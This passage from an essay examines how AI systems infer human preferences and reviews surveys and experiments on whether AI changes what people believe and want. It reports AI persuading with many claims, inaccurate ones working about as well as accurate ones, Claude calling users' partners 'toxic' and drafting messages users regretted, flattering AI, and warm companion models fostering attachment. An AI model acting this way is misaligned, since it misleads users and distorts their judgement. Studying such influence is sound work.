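Watching people might seem to avoid these problems, because nobody has to ask them anything. But an observer needs some idea of how people get from what they want to what they do. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, AI researchers usually assume that people roughly maximise a reward function, a rule that scores each option, but sometimes slip. The method that companies use to train chatbots on people's comparisons between answers assumes this as well. The most common version makes the probability of a choice c depend on its expected score U(c):

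P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The number β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more often she takes the best option.

Suppose a mother owns a robot that can fold towels, and would be one unit better off if she let it. With β = 1, the formula gives a 27% chance that she folds them herself on any one Saturday, and about a one in 500,000 chance that she does so ten Saturdays in a row. An AI system that relies on the formula will therefore conclude that she likes folding towels. It cannot attribute the folding to habit, because it treats each mistake as independent of the others, and a habit makes her repeat the same mistake.

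The natural remedy is to let the system learn people's mistakes along with their wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed why behaviour alone cannot support this. They call everything that turns a person's wants into actions, including her biases, a planner, p. If R is her reward function and π is what she does in each situation, then

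p(R) = π

The observer sees only the behaviour, π, and has to work out both the planner, p, and the reward function, R. This is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say what they are. For any R, some planner paired with it produces the observed behaviour.

The towels make a small example. The observer sees one choice, in which the mother folds by hand while the robot stands idle. Here are three readings of it, with made-up scores for what she wants:

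| Reading | Score for folding by hand | Score for letting the robot fold | How she decides | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She enjoys folding | 1 | 0 | Takes the option she values more | Leave the towels to her |
| She is stuck in a habit | 0 | 1 | Takes the option she values less | Take over |
| She doesn't mind | 0 | 0 | Folds by hand whatever the scores | Either |

All three readings predict exactly what she did, but they lead to different recommendations. Armstrong and Mindermann construct the same kinds of reading for any behaviour, however complicated. One gives a person a score of 1 for whatever she does, which makes her perfectly rational. Another reverses both the scores and the planner, so she wants the opposite of everything she does and reliably fails to get it. In the third, she wants nothing and simply behaves as she does.

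Armstrong and Mindermann find that more observation does not help, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. If the mother also folds towels when she is ill or late for work, that behavior would also fit each reading.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The explanation that a person wants whatever she does requires little more than a description of what she does. A realistic explanation also has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, for example that anchoring seems to distort people's prices for chocolate more than for wine. The simplest explanation is therefore likely to be useless. An explanation that reverses both the wants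 and the planner in the realistic one is also almost exactly as short as the realistic one, because it only adds two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument depends on the programming language used to measure program length, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest. They assume a "reasonable" language, one that can express simple operations such as reversing a sign in a few symbols. They also argue, but do not prove, that the realistic account is complex. But their claim about reversed wants does not depend on that complexity, and it is the more worrying claim because a machine that acted on reversed wants would pursue what people most want to avoid.

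### What would settle the matter

People rule out the reading that the mother wants the opposite of everything she does because they bring assumptions about what wanting and making mistakes look like. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. For example, an observer might assume that people usually get what they want when they have time to think, or that later regret signals a mistake. If the mother sighs over the towels and afterwards says she should have let the robot do it, the second assumption favours habit over enjoyment as the explanation. Without that assumption, her sigh and remark, like the rest of her behaviour, would fit all three readings.

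Allcott and colleagues needed an assumption of this kind to attribute part of people's phone use to poor self-control. They assumed that people's plans, rather than their later behaviour, showed what they really wanted. The same phone records are also consistent with people enjoying Instagram and making overly strict plans. Most people would side with the economists, but the records alone don't show which interpretation is right.

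Armstrong and Mindermann trace the point to David Hume, who argued that statements about what is cannot by themselves establish what ought to be. Normative assumptions come from people's shared judgments about one another, but those judgments do not always agree. The paper cites research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. It also cites experiments in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Asking the mother how rational she is does not solve the problem either, because her answer can depend on the order of the questions.

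The limits of the human mind might be a more scientific source of assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models in which people make good use of limited time and attention, so that many apparent biases are sensible shortcuts. This would rule out a person who always does the opposite of what she wants, because no shortcut would produce that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that the approach is enough. They think it is extremely hard to carry out, and that explaining biases as suited to some ancestral environment wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

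Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. She might stay in because she wants money and trusts the odds, or because she wants to please Bob by letting him win and takes his confident play as a sign that he has those two cards. Her action is the same either way, but her calculation differs. An engineer could find out how a computer program made this choice by reading its code, but to do the same for Alice, a researcher would first have to know what the signals in her brain mean.

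In practice, the result still allows machines to learn from behaviour, provided that someone supplies reasonable assumptions. Those assumptions are then part of the specification. A company that builds a household robot has to decide, usually before meeting the mother, whether to treat her folding by hand as a pleasure or a habit.

### Machines that people have never used

All these difficulties are worse for a machine that does not exist yet or that few people own, because observers have little or no behaviour to interpret. Researchers can ask people what they would want from it, but people have to form their answers from whatever information the question gives them, perhaps including the price. If a family first hears about home robots through an advertisement for a $20,000 model, it may take that price as what a robot is worth. The replications suggest that this effect is modest for familiar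 goods, but they provide much less evidence about goods nobody has tried.

Plott would let people practise. This is good advice for a keyboard or a gamble, because a few more rounds are unlikely to change what anyone cares about. But practising with a household robot means living with it, perhaps for months. If the parents then gave firm and consistent answers about daily fresh sheets, those answers might reflect a preference they had discovered or one that living with the robot had created.

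Varying the initial setting could help separate the two. A manufacturer could ship some robots set to change the beds daily and others weekly, and let owners alter the setting at any time. If similar families settled on about the same schedule after a year, regardless of the original setting, Plott's account would seem right for sheets. If most families came to insist on the schedule their robot arrived with, their answers would largely reflect the factory setting.

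## What do people say they want machines to do, and how far do the answers guide us?

Asking people what they want is faster and cheaper than shipping robots with different settings and waiting a year. Since 2025, researchers have done so on a far larger scale than the household survey for *BEHAVIOR-1K*. They have mostly asked about work on computers, some of which AI can already do.

### Which tasks would workers hand over?

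In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues at Stanford University (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations which of their own tasks they wanted AI to do. They ran the survey from January to May 2025 and called the database WORKBank. They took the tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and kept only those that people do on a computer at least once a month.

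Workers first answered a few open questions about their jobs aloud, then rated only tasks they had done before. For each task, they first said how much they feared being replaced and how much they enjoyed the work. They then imagined an AI that could do the task completely and rated how much they would want it to, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Shao and colleagues averaged these ratings for each of 844 tasks.

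The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks but reached 4 for only 7%. Tax preparers gave the top rating of 5 to having AI schedule their appointments, and payroll clerks gave 4.6 to recording corrections to past pay. Travel clerks gave 1.5 to tracing lost baggage, and editors gave 1.6 to writing articles. In arts, design and media, 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3. One worker in that sector wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious, but added, "No content creation." People who wanted a task automated most often said it would free their time for more valuable work.

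The scores for single tasks are shakier than these examples suggest. Shao and colleagues found that differences between tasks accounted for only about 5% of the variation in ratings, after they adjusted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes. The rest came from people disagreeing about the same task. The variance between tasks was 0.066 and the remaining variance was 1.254, so if n people rate each task, the share of variation in the task averages that reflects real differences between tasks is

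0.066 / (0.066 + 1.254/n)

The workers gave 7,016 ratings, which is at most about eight per task. With eight ratings per task, the share is 30%, and the other 70% depends on who happened to answer. The highest and lowest scores are the most doubtful, because a few unusual raters can greatly shift an average of so few ratings. Shao and colleagues found a much clearer signal in a subset of 238 tasks, but they chose those tasks partly because workers agreed about them.

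The result for arts, design and media is more reliable because it pools many tasks. Editors and graphic designers account for eight of the 20 tasks in the database that people least want machines to do. One of the eight is typing information into a computer to create layouts, which sounds tedious, so designers may have been judging AI in their profession more than each task.

Like *BEHAVIOR-1K*, WORKBank covers only things that people already do. Workers also judged AI by the tools of early 2025. In the spoken part of the survey, 28% voiced worries or negative feelings about AI, and 45% of those did not trust it to be accurate or capable. The rating question told workers to assume the AI could do the task, but people may find that hard to imagine. A low score could mean a worker wants to keep the task, or only that she expects a chatbot to do it badly.

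Shao and colleagues' data offer a rough check on whether using AI changes what people want from it. People who used language models at work every day did not clearly want more automation than people who used them less. However, the comparison held people's attitudes to AI constant, so it would miss any effect of use that came from changing those attitudes.

### Do builders and users follow these wants?

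Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts how well current systems could do each task. The experts' ratings correlated only weakly with workers' wishes (0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). For about 32% of the tasks, experts thought AI could do the work but workers had little wish to give it up. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary in nearly half of the tasks.

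The researchers then used a language model to match tasks with companies backed by Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups. They were concerned that 41% of the matches involved tasks workers had little wish to automate. But such tasks make up 44% of the database, so 41% is close to the share one would expect if the start-ups had ignored workers' wishes.

Use of AI did not follow stated wants closely either. The ten occupations whose workers were most eager for automation accounted for only 1.26% of the use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in the winter of 2024–25. Shao and colleagues suggest that usage records mainly reflect early adopters, which is likely. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people work in those occupations. And because the comparison is between what one group said they wanted and what another group did, it does not show that anyone acted against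 their own stated wants.

### Wishes told to a chatbot

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about AI, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week. Claude itself conducted the interviews. It asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?", and followed up on the answers. Claude then sorted each person's answer into one main category. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, gives these shares:

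| Main wish | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Professional excellence (better, more meaningful work) | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation (growth, health, companionship) | 13.7% |
| Life management (schedules, mental load) | 13.5% |
| Time freedom (family, hobbies, rest) | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Societal transformation (curing disease, reducing poverty) | 9.4% |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% |
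| Learning and growth | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% |

When Claude asked people whether AI had ever taken a step towards what they wished for, 81% said yes. One German was still waiting for an AI that would clean the windows and empty the dishwasher to free up time for painting and poetry, and complained that so far AI was doing the painting and poetry while the chores were left to people.

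These wishes are broader than the tasks in WORKBank, and an open question lets people name things that no job catalogue lists. But the categories depend on how far the interviewer, Claude, pressed. Many people began by talking about productivity, and when Claude asked what they hoped it would make possible, some said more time with their families. Anthropic takes the second answer to be the real wish. It may be, but people often form preferences in response to a question, and asking about deeper hopes encourages deeper answers. Without the follow-up, someone who mentioned family might have been counted under professional excellence instead of time freedom.

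People also worried about many of the things they wanted. Half mentioned saving time, while 18% said the savings were illusory, for example because they had to check the AI's work or their employers came to expect more. A third saw benefits for learning, and 17% feared losing the ability to think for themselves. While 22% saw benefits for decision-making, 37% complained that unreliable answers got in the way. For emotional support, 16% saw benefits and 12% worried about dependence; for economic opportunity, 28% saw benefits and 18% had worries.

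The same people often held both views. Those who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it. The order of the questions may explain some of this, since Claude first asked for a hopeful vision and then asked how AI might go against it. Anthropic replies that the order should have affected all five pairs about equally, whereas the strength of the link varied from 1.6 to 3 times. This is a fair point, but the effect could differ between pairs if some wishes bring their drawbacks to mind more easily than others.

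The results also depend on how Claude sorted the answers. Unreliability worried 27% of people when Claude classified their answers to the question about concerns, but 37% when it counted anyone who discussed the problem substantively anywhere in the interview. Claude, the company's own product, both asked the questions and sorted the answers, and the people answering already found it useful enough to keep using. A student in Japan felt that Claude was deciding where to draw the line in their relationship, and added that "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion".

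In April 2026, Anthropic launched another study, the Economic Index Survey, and linked about 9,700 people's answers to records of how they used Claude. When asked to "dream big" about the economy in ten years, over half hoped for meaningful work alongside AI, and just over half hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. About a third wanted the gains shared widely. The sample was far from typical of the public, since about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic also left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period it studied, which would exclude people who tried Claude and gave up.

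In the linked records, people who more often handed whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about how AI would affect their pay, job security and sense of meaning. Delegating may have made them more optimistic, or they may have delegated more because they were already optimistic. Anthropic found much the same pattern after accounting for how long people had used Claude, which it treats as a sign of enthusiasm. Length of use is a crude measure of enthusiasm, and Anthropic accepts that it cannot rule out the second explanation.

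### Is AI heading for the enjoyable tasks?

Workers in WORKBank were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, although the correlation was weak (−0.28). In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI is most likely to affect the tasks workers enjoy. They asked 202 American workers to rate 171 familiar tasks on 33 questions about topics such as happiness, freedom and contact with other people. To cover more of the economy, they told GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to play a worker in each occupation and rate 10,131 tasks. They used an index based on AI patents to judge which tasks AI could plausibly do or greatly speed up.

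In the simulated ratings, the tasks most exposed to AI scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom. Less exposed tasks scored higher for emotional awareness, meeting in person, building relationships and social connection. When Ranjit and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the real workers' ratings, six of these seven differences held up. The difference in creativity did not, so that finding depends on the model's simulated ratings.

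The researchers checked GPT-4o's ratings carefully, but the checks are less reassuring than they appear. On a five-point scale, the model's ratings differed from workers' by 1.1 points on average, about as much as workers' ratings differed from each other. But the researchers counted differences between groups of tasks as small as 0.1 points, so a slight overall bias in the model's ratings could create one. Adding GPT-4o's ratings to the workers' raised a standard measure of agreement by 0.108, but agreement still rose by 0.079 when the researchers randomly shuffled the model's ratings among the tasks. Most of the increase therefore did not depend on the model matching how workers felt about any particular task.

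GPT-4o is also limited to what people had written before its training ended. If AI tools are now changing how people feel about drafting or design, the simulated workers' answers probably won't reflect that. The real workers' answers were limited in a different way, because they rated tasks from the same government catalogue that Shao and colleagues used.

The two studies do not fully agree. The experts in WORKBank rated AI as slightly more capable where workers wanted it more. If AI were mainly heading for work that people enjoy and want to keep, we would expect the opposite. But patents and expert opinion measure different things, and neither shows what employers have automated.

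Ranjit and colleagues also asked 197 developers how AI should behave. Developers favoured polite systems, while workers preferred straightforward ones. The human ratings alone confirmed this difference. Developers' preferences affect which tools workers get, and workers base their answers to the next survey on their experience with those tools.

### Asking the same people twice

A survey taken once cannot show whether using a tool changed what someone wanted. In *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh (2026) followed staff at North Carolina's transport department through an eight-week trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. They compared 124 employees' answers before the training with their answers in the final week.

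On average, staff found Copilot less useful than they had expected. Their trust in it and their intention to use it hardly changed. Afterwards, fewer of them worried about accuracy and privacy, but more of them worried about jobs and skills. Writing messages and summarising held up fairly well as uses, while making charts and presentations declined.

Many people's answers changed in ways the averages don't show. Shoghli and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their first answers. By the end, 40% of the "Skeptics" had become "Cautiously Positive", and 68% of the "Champions" had become less enthusiastic. Some of this would have happened without Copilot. People who give unusually high or low answers one month tend to give more ordinary ones later, because extreme scores are partly due to chance. The groups' sizes changed only modestly, as one would expect if many people were just moving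 back towards the middle.

The researchers compared employees only with their own earlier answers, not with staff who didn't have Copilot, so we can't tell how much the answers would have changed anyway. The wording also changed slightly, asking first what people expected and later what they had experienced. And the researchers measured whether people accepted the tool, not which tasks they wanted to give up. The results are better evidence that experience corrects expectations than that it changes wants.

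Surveys can show that public opinion has changed without following the same people over time. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,500 people in Switzerland in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and about as many in the summer of 2023, whether AI should help make decisions in seven situations. The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions entirely to people rose from 18% to 26%. But Baumann and colleagues surveyed a different sample each time, so they cannot say whether using ChatGPT changed people's minds. News coverage of AI also tripled, and many people may have been reacting to that.

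### One rating, a year apart

Suppose a transport planner has to write the minutes of public meetings. Before her office has an AI tool, she rates automating this task 2 out of 5. The office then buys a program that drafts minutes from a recording, and a year later she rates automating the task 4.

She may have learned something, for example that the drafts are accurate and nobody misses her careful phrasing. Or she may have got used to pressing a button, so writing the minutes herself now feels like a chore, although she could do it as well as ever. She may also have lost some of her skill. If a meeting that once took her 50 minutes to write up now takes 70, she has more reason to want the program.

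Her two scores fit all three explanations. To separate them, the department could randomly divide a few hundred planners into groups. One group carries on without the program. Another also writes by hand, but regularly sees the program's drafts of its own meetings and a count of the errors. The rest use the program. After a year, half of the users take a refresher course in writing minutes and go on using the program as before. If everyone started at 2, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

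| Group | Average score | Time to write minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 2.0 | 50 minutes |
| Sees the drafts, writes by hand | 2.8 | 50 minutes |
| Uses the program | 4.0 | 70 minutes |
| Uses the program, then takes the course | 3.0 | 50 minutes |

Seeing the drafts showed people how good the program is and raised the score by 0.8. Using it added another 1.2. The course restored the users' speed and removed 1.0 of that 1.2, so most of the increase from use came from lost skill. The remaining 0.2 could be habit, or something planners can learn only by using the program. To find out which, the department could take the program away from the retrained users for several weeks. A habit should fade in that time, as people's phone use did when researchers paid them to cut it, but what they had learned should stay.

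If learning explained the whole change, the office could treat the 4 as a better-informed version of the 2. If lost skill explained it, the higher score would partly measure harm the program had done, and a program that damaged planners' skills more might score even higher. The office could not tell which explanation was right by asking the planners. In the Economic Index Survey, 68% of people said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most said so about as often as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that people can report learning more while their skills are eroding, so the department would need the timed test.

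## Do AI systems change what their users want?

A program that drafts minutes may change what a planner wants without discussing those wants with her. A chatbot can also talk to people about what they should think and do, so it has more ways to influence them. Researchers have run many experiments on this influence, but they have measured four different things: beliefs, opinions, choices and lasting wants.

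Suppose a man talks to an AI assistant about cycling to work. If he comes to think that cycling is safer than he had assumed, his beliefs have changed. If he decides that the council should build a cycle lane, his opinions have changed. If he hires a bike on Saturday, he has made a choice. He has acquired a lasting want only if he still prefers cycling a year later, without further encouragement, when the roads, the prices and what he knows about accidents are the same as before he started.

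Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish mental states that describe the world from those that move people to change it. Opinions usually combine the two. The man may have formed his opinion of the cycle lane because he now believes it would save lives, while his desire for fewer road deaths is unchanged. Franklin and colleagues also point out that behaviour often comes before a preference, so he might acquire a taste for cycling from Saturday's ride. A change in belief, opinion or behaviour can lead to a lasting want, but researchers have to check whether it did.

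### Beliefs

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) reports a series of experiments on beliefs with 1,401 people. In one experiment, people judged whether sets of 12 faces were more happy or more sad. They did this 150 times on their own. In another 300 trials, they answered, saw a biased AI's answer and could then change their own. They changed it in about 33% of the trials in which the AI's answer differed from theirs, and in 0.3% of those in which it matched. Working with the AI made people's judgements more biased.

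AI can also reduce a bias. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, ChatGPT-written descriptions that reinforced stereotypes made people's judgements of men and women more stereotyped, while those that challenged stereotypes reversed the pattern. Both this experiment and the one with faces are about people's judgements, which can change without any change in what people want.

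### Opinions

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment on opinions, in which 1,506 people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. It was based on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and the researchers had set it to argue for one side. A control group wrote without help. The assistant affected both what people wrote and what they said about social media in a survey afterwards.

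The survey came soon after the writing, so the result doesn't show how long the change lasted. Jakesch and colleagues also chose a strongly opinionated model and a topic on which few people have entrenched views. The experiment therefore shows that such influence is possible, but gives little indication of how large the effect is in everyday use.

The follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, reports two experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People probably hold firmer views on these topics. But the researchers again measured opinions in a survey after the task.

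*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. People rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten UK policy proposals, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

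The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and AI moved them about 13 points more than the control chat.

AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When AI was limited to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed people's minds more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

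This makes it doubtful that people's wants changed. Someone who hears 37 claims about a housing policy may support it because she now thinks it will lower rents, which she already wanted. If some of the claims were false, the AI has misled her about how to get what she wants. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell whether each claim added something or whether a long list made the case look strong. Either way, people could have changed their opinions without changing what they ultimately cared about.

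The opinions also mostly changed back. The researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 rated the same policies. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Any detectable effect so long after one short conversation is surprising, but this one is small. Someone who talks to an assistant every day might be influenced more, because each conversation could renew the effect of the last.

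### Choices

In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. Participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

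This was a real choice, though giving away a small bonus is easier than setting up a monthly donation. The choice doesn't necessarily reflect a new want, because the researchers had told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, and many people may already have wanted to help children.

Making a choice can change what a person wants. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preferences had been weak. If that had happened here, people who talked to the AI might also have been more generous the next time. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another chance to donate and detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out an advantage for the AI of up to five percentage points over the canvassers.

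### Wanting a companion more while liking it less

Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience (enjoying it) and wanting it (feeling driven to seek it again). The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes that he hardly enjoys any more. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether liking and wanting also diverge in people who use AI companions.

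Kirk and colleagues made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They did this by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal calculations. A larger multiple of the pattern made the model warmer, and a negative multiple made it colder. The warm versions, which the researchers call "relationship-seeking", joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the user.

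The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions, and either to emotional and personal topics or to UK politics. People talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. The results compare the warm versions with the cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100:

| What people rated | How much higher with warm versions | What happened over the month |
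|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 points | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points | Rose in general, and faster with warmer versions |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 points | Fell in general, and faster with warmer versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points | Asked only at the start and end |

People who talked to a warm version of an AI system found it less engaging as the weeks went by, but became sadder about their conversations ending. Most of that increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access.

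The last row comes closest to measuring a changed want, because Kirk and colleagues asked people about it before and after the month and adjusted for their first answers. New facts are also a less likely explanation than in the persuasion experiments, because the AI was not giving people reasons to want a companion. Emotional conversations had a similar effect, raising the intention to seek AI companionship by 7.5 points compared with political ones. Repetition seems to matter. In a separate study, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and its warmth had no detectable effect on that intention a month later.

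This evidence is limited because people only said what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they did it. The researchers asked them at the end of the month, not weeks after they had stopped using the AI, so the effect may have faded later, as the opinions did. Everyone in the trial also used some version of the AI, so part of the 5.8 points could come from the cold versions putting people off companionship.

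In the researchers' one test of behaviour, people could spend a little extra time at the end saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. But people who had used warm versions were not significantly more likely to do so than those who had used cold ones.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of people came to want the AI more, judging by their sadness at parting, while liking it less. Some people's ratings would move in opposite directions by chance, so the comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. The researchers estimate one more for every 11 when people also had emotional conversations.

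The month of warm conversations had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. However, the models in the trial were not designed for therapy, so these results are weak evidence about the effects of a therapeutic chatbot.

Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects on attachment and on the wish for future companionship, while the warmest put some people off. The researchers also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and newer ones tended to be warmer. On their warmth scale from −1 to 1, the effects were strongest at 0.5, and the median 2025 model scored about 0.3.

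### Letting a chatbot judge right and wrong

Some people ask AI directly what they ought to value. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

The researchers say that a person's value judgements are distorted when they are not true to her own values, meaning her lasting principles rather than passing preferences. In one example, someone thinks a forest is ecologically important but, under unconscious pressure from a conversation with an AI, puts economic needs first. Conversations rarely reveal what people's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. They counted that potential as present when users handed moral judgements over to Claude.

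Anthropic rated how much users let Claude decide what is right, on a scale from none to severe. In a mild case, the user occasionally asks for Claude's view but makes up her own mind. In a moderate case, she regularly lets Claude decide, and in a severe case she does so systematically. Anthropic estimates that about one in 2,100 conversations is severe. In a typical case, a user asked whether she was in the wrong in a quarrel with her partner, and Claude called the partner "toxic" or told her to leave. Users usually asked for these verdicts and seldom argued with them.

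Another Claude model did the rating. When checked against people's ratings, over 95% of its ratings were within one level. But the scale has only four levels, and mistaking a moderate case for a severe one would not count as an error. The frequency is therefore only a rough estimate.

The researchers found no case in the December conversations in which a user's value judgements had actually become distorted. This is weak evidence that none had, because they could detect distortion only if the user expressed something like regret in the same conversation. Suppose a woman leaves her partner on Claude's advice and comes to value independence much more than she used to. She may never regret leaving, because she now judges the decision by the value Claude encouraged. With this method, the researchers might detect that Claude had overruled her values, but they would probably miss a lasting change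 in them.

The researchers did find people acting in ways they regretted. Some sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me". Signs of such actions appeared in about one in 5,500 conversations. In these cases, AI changed what people did, but their regret suggests that their wants had stayed the same.

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that people's value judgements or actions had actually become distorted. This is partly a result of the method, because regret was one of the signs. Conversations in which people had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still got an above-average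 share of thumbs up.

People who rate conversations may differ from other users, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. Still, experiments on flattery have found a similar pattern. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that flattering AI could make people less willing to repair a conflict while increasing their trust in the AI and their preference for it. A company that trained a model on such approval could end up rewarding the model for influencing its users.

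### Self-selection and welcome change

People who rely heavily on AI may have differed from others before they started using it, so if they are lonelier, AI may not be the cause. In a survey Kirk and colleagues ran before their trial, a third of respondents had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, and heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have done so.

The same problem affects trends over time. Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distorting people's beliefs, values or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have been influencing people more, people may have become more willing to discuss personal matters, or a different group of users may have started giving ratings.

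Random assignment solves this problem within a trial, but the people in the trial may still differ from ordinary users. Most participants in the persuasion and companionship experiments talked to an AI because researchers paid them to. Someone who seeks out an AI companion on their own might respond more strongly than these participants, or might already be so attached that another month makes little difference.

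Even a large, lasting change in what people want isn't necessarily bad. A good teacher can get a bored pupil to love geometry, and a therapist can help a man lose his desire to drink. A survey would show a large change in what both people want, and both would probably be grateful for it. If an AI tutor changed the pupil's wants in the same way, few parents would object.

Sharma and colleagues do not regard deferring to someone, changing one's behaviour or losing a skill as harmful in itself. For example, a sailor who uses GPS may forget how to navigate by the stars without losing anything he cares about. On this view, it matters that the planner writes minutes more slowly only if that skill helps her to see things accurately, judge for herself or act on her values.

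But gratitude alone does not show that a change was good. The pupil judges her lessons by the love of geometry they gave her, much as the family judges its robot by its new taste for fresh sheets. The man who stopped drinking has further evidence that his change was good if he entered therapy because he wanted to lose the desire to drink. Researchers could look for such cases by asking people before a trial which of their wants they would like to change, then comparing the answers with how their wants changed.

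### What a better trial would measure

The persuasion experiments followed people for up to ten months, but most had only brief contact with the AI. The companionship trial involved four weeks of regular use, but it did not measure what people wanted some time after they stopped. A better trial would measure people's wants and beliefs before they started using an assistant, several times over perhaps a year of regular use, and again a few months after they stopped.

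The trial would need a comparison group without an assistant. This is difficult now that so many people have one, but researchers could pay people to give it up for a while, as Allcott and colleagues did with Facebook. They could also offer both groups real choices, such as between a free month with an AI companion and tickets to an event they could attend with a friend, to avoid relying only on what people say.

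Such a trial would also have to be large. For two groups of equal size, a standard rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each is

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's ratings and δ is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. The rule gives them about an 80% chance of detecting it. If σ is 25 points, detecting a six-point difference, about the size of the effect on companionship, requires roughly 280 people in each group. Detecting a two-point difference, about what remained of AI's effect on opinions after ten months, requires 2,500 in each group. Researchers would have to recruit more to allow for dropouts.

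The company might well replace the assistant with a new model before a year-long trial ended. The researchers could keep the old version running for everyone in the trial, but their results might not apply to the new one. If they instead let participants receive updates as ordinary users do, they would learn the effect of having an assistant for a year, but not which version caused it.

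## What goes wrong when a machine learns wants that it also changes?

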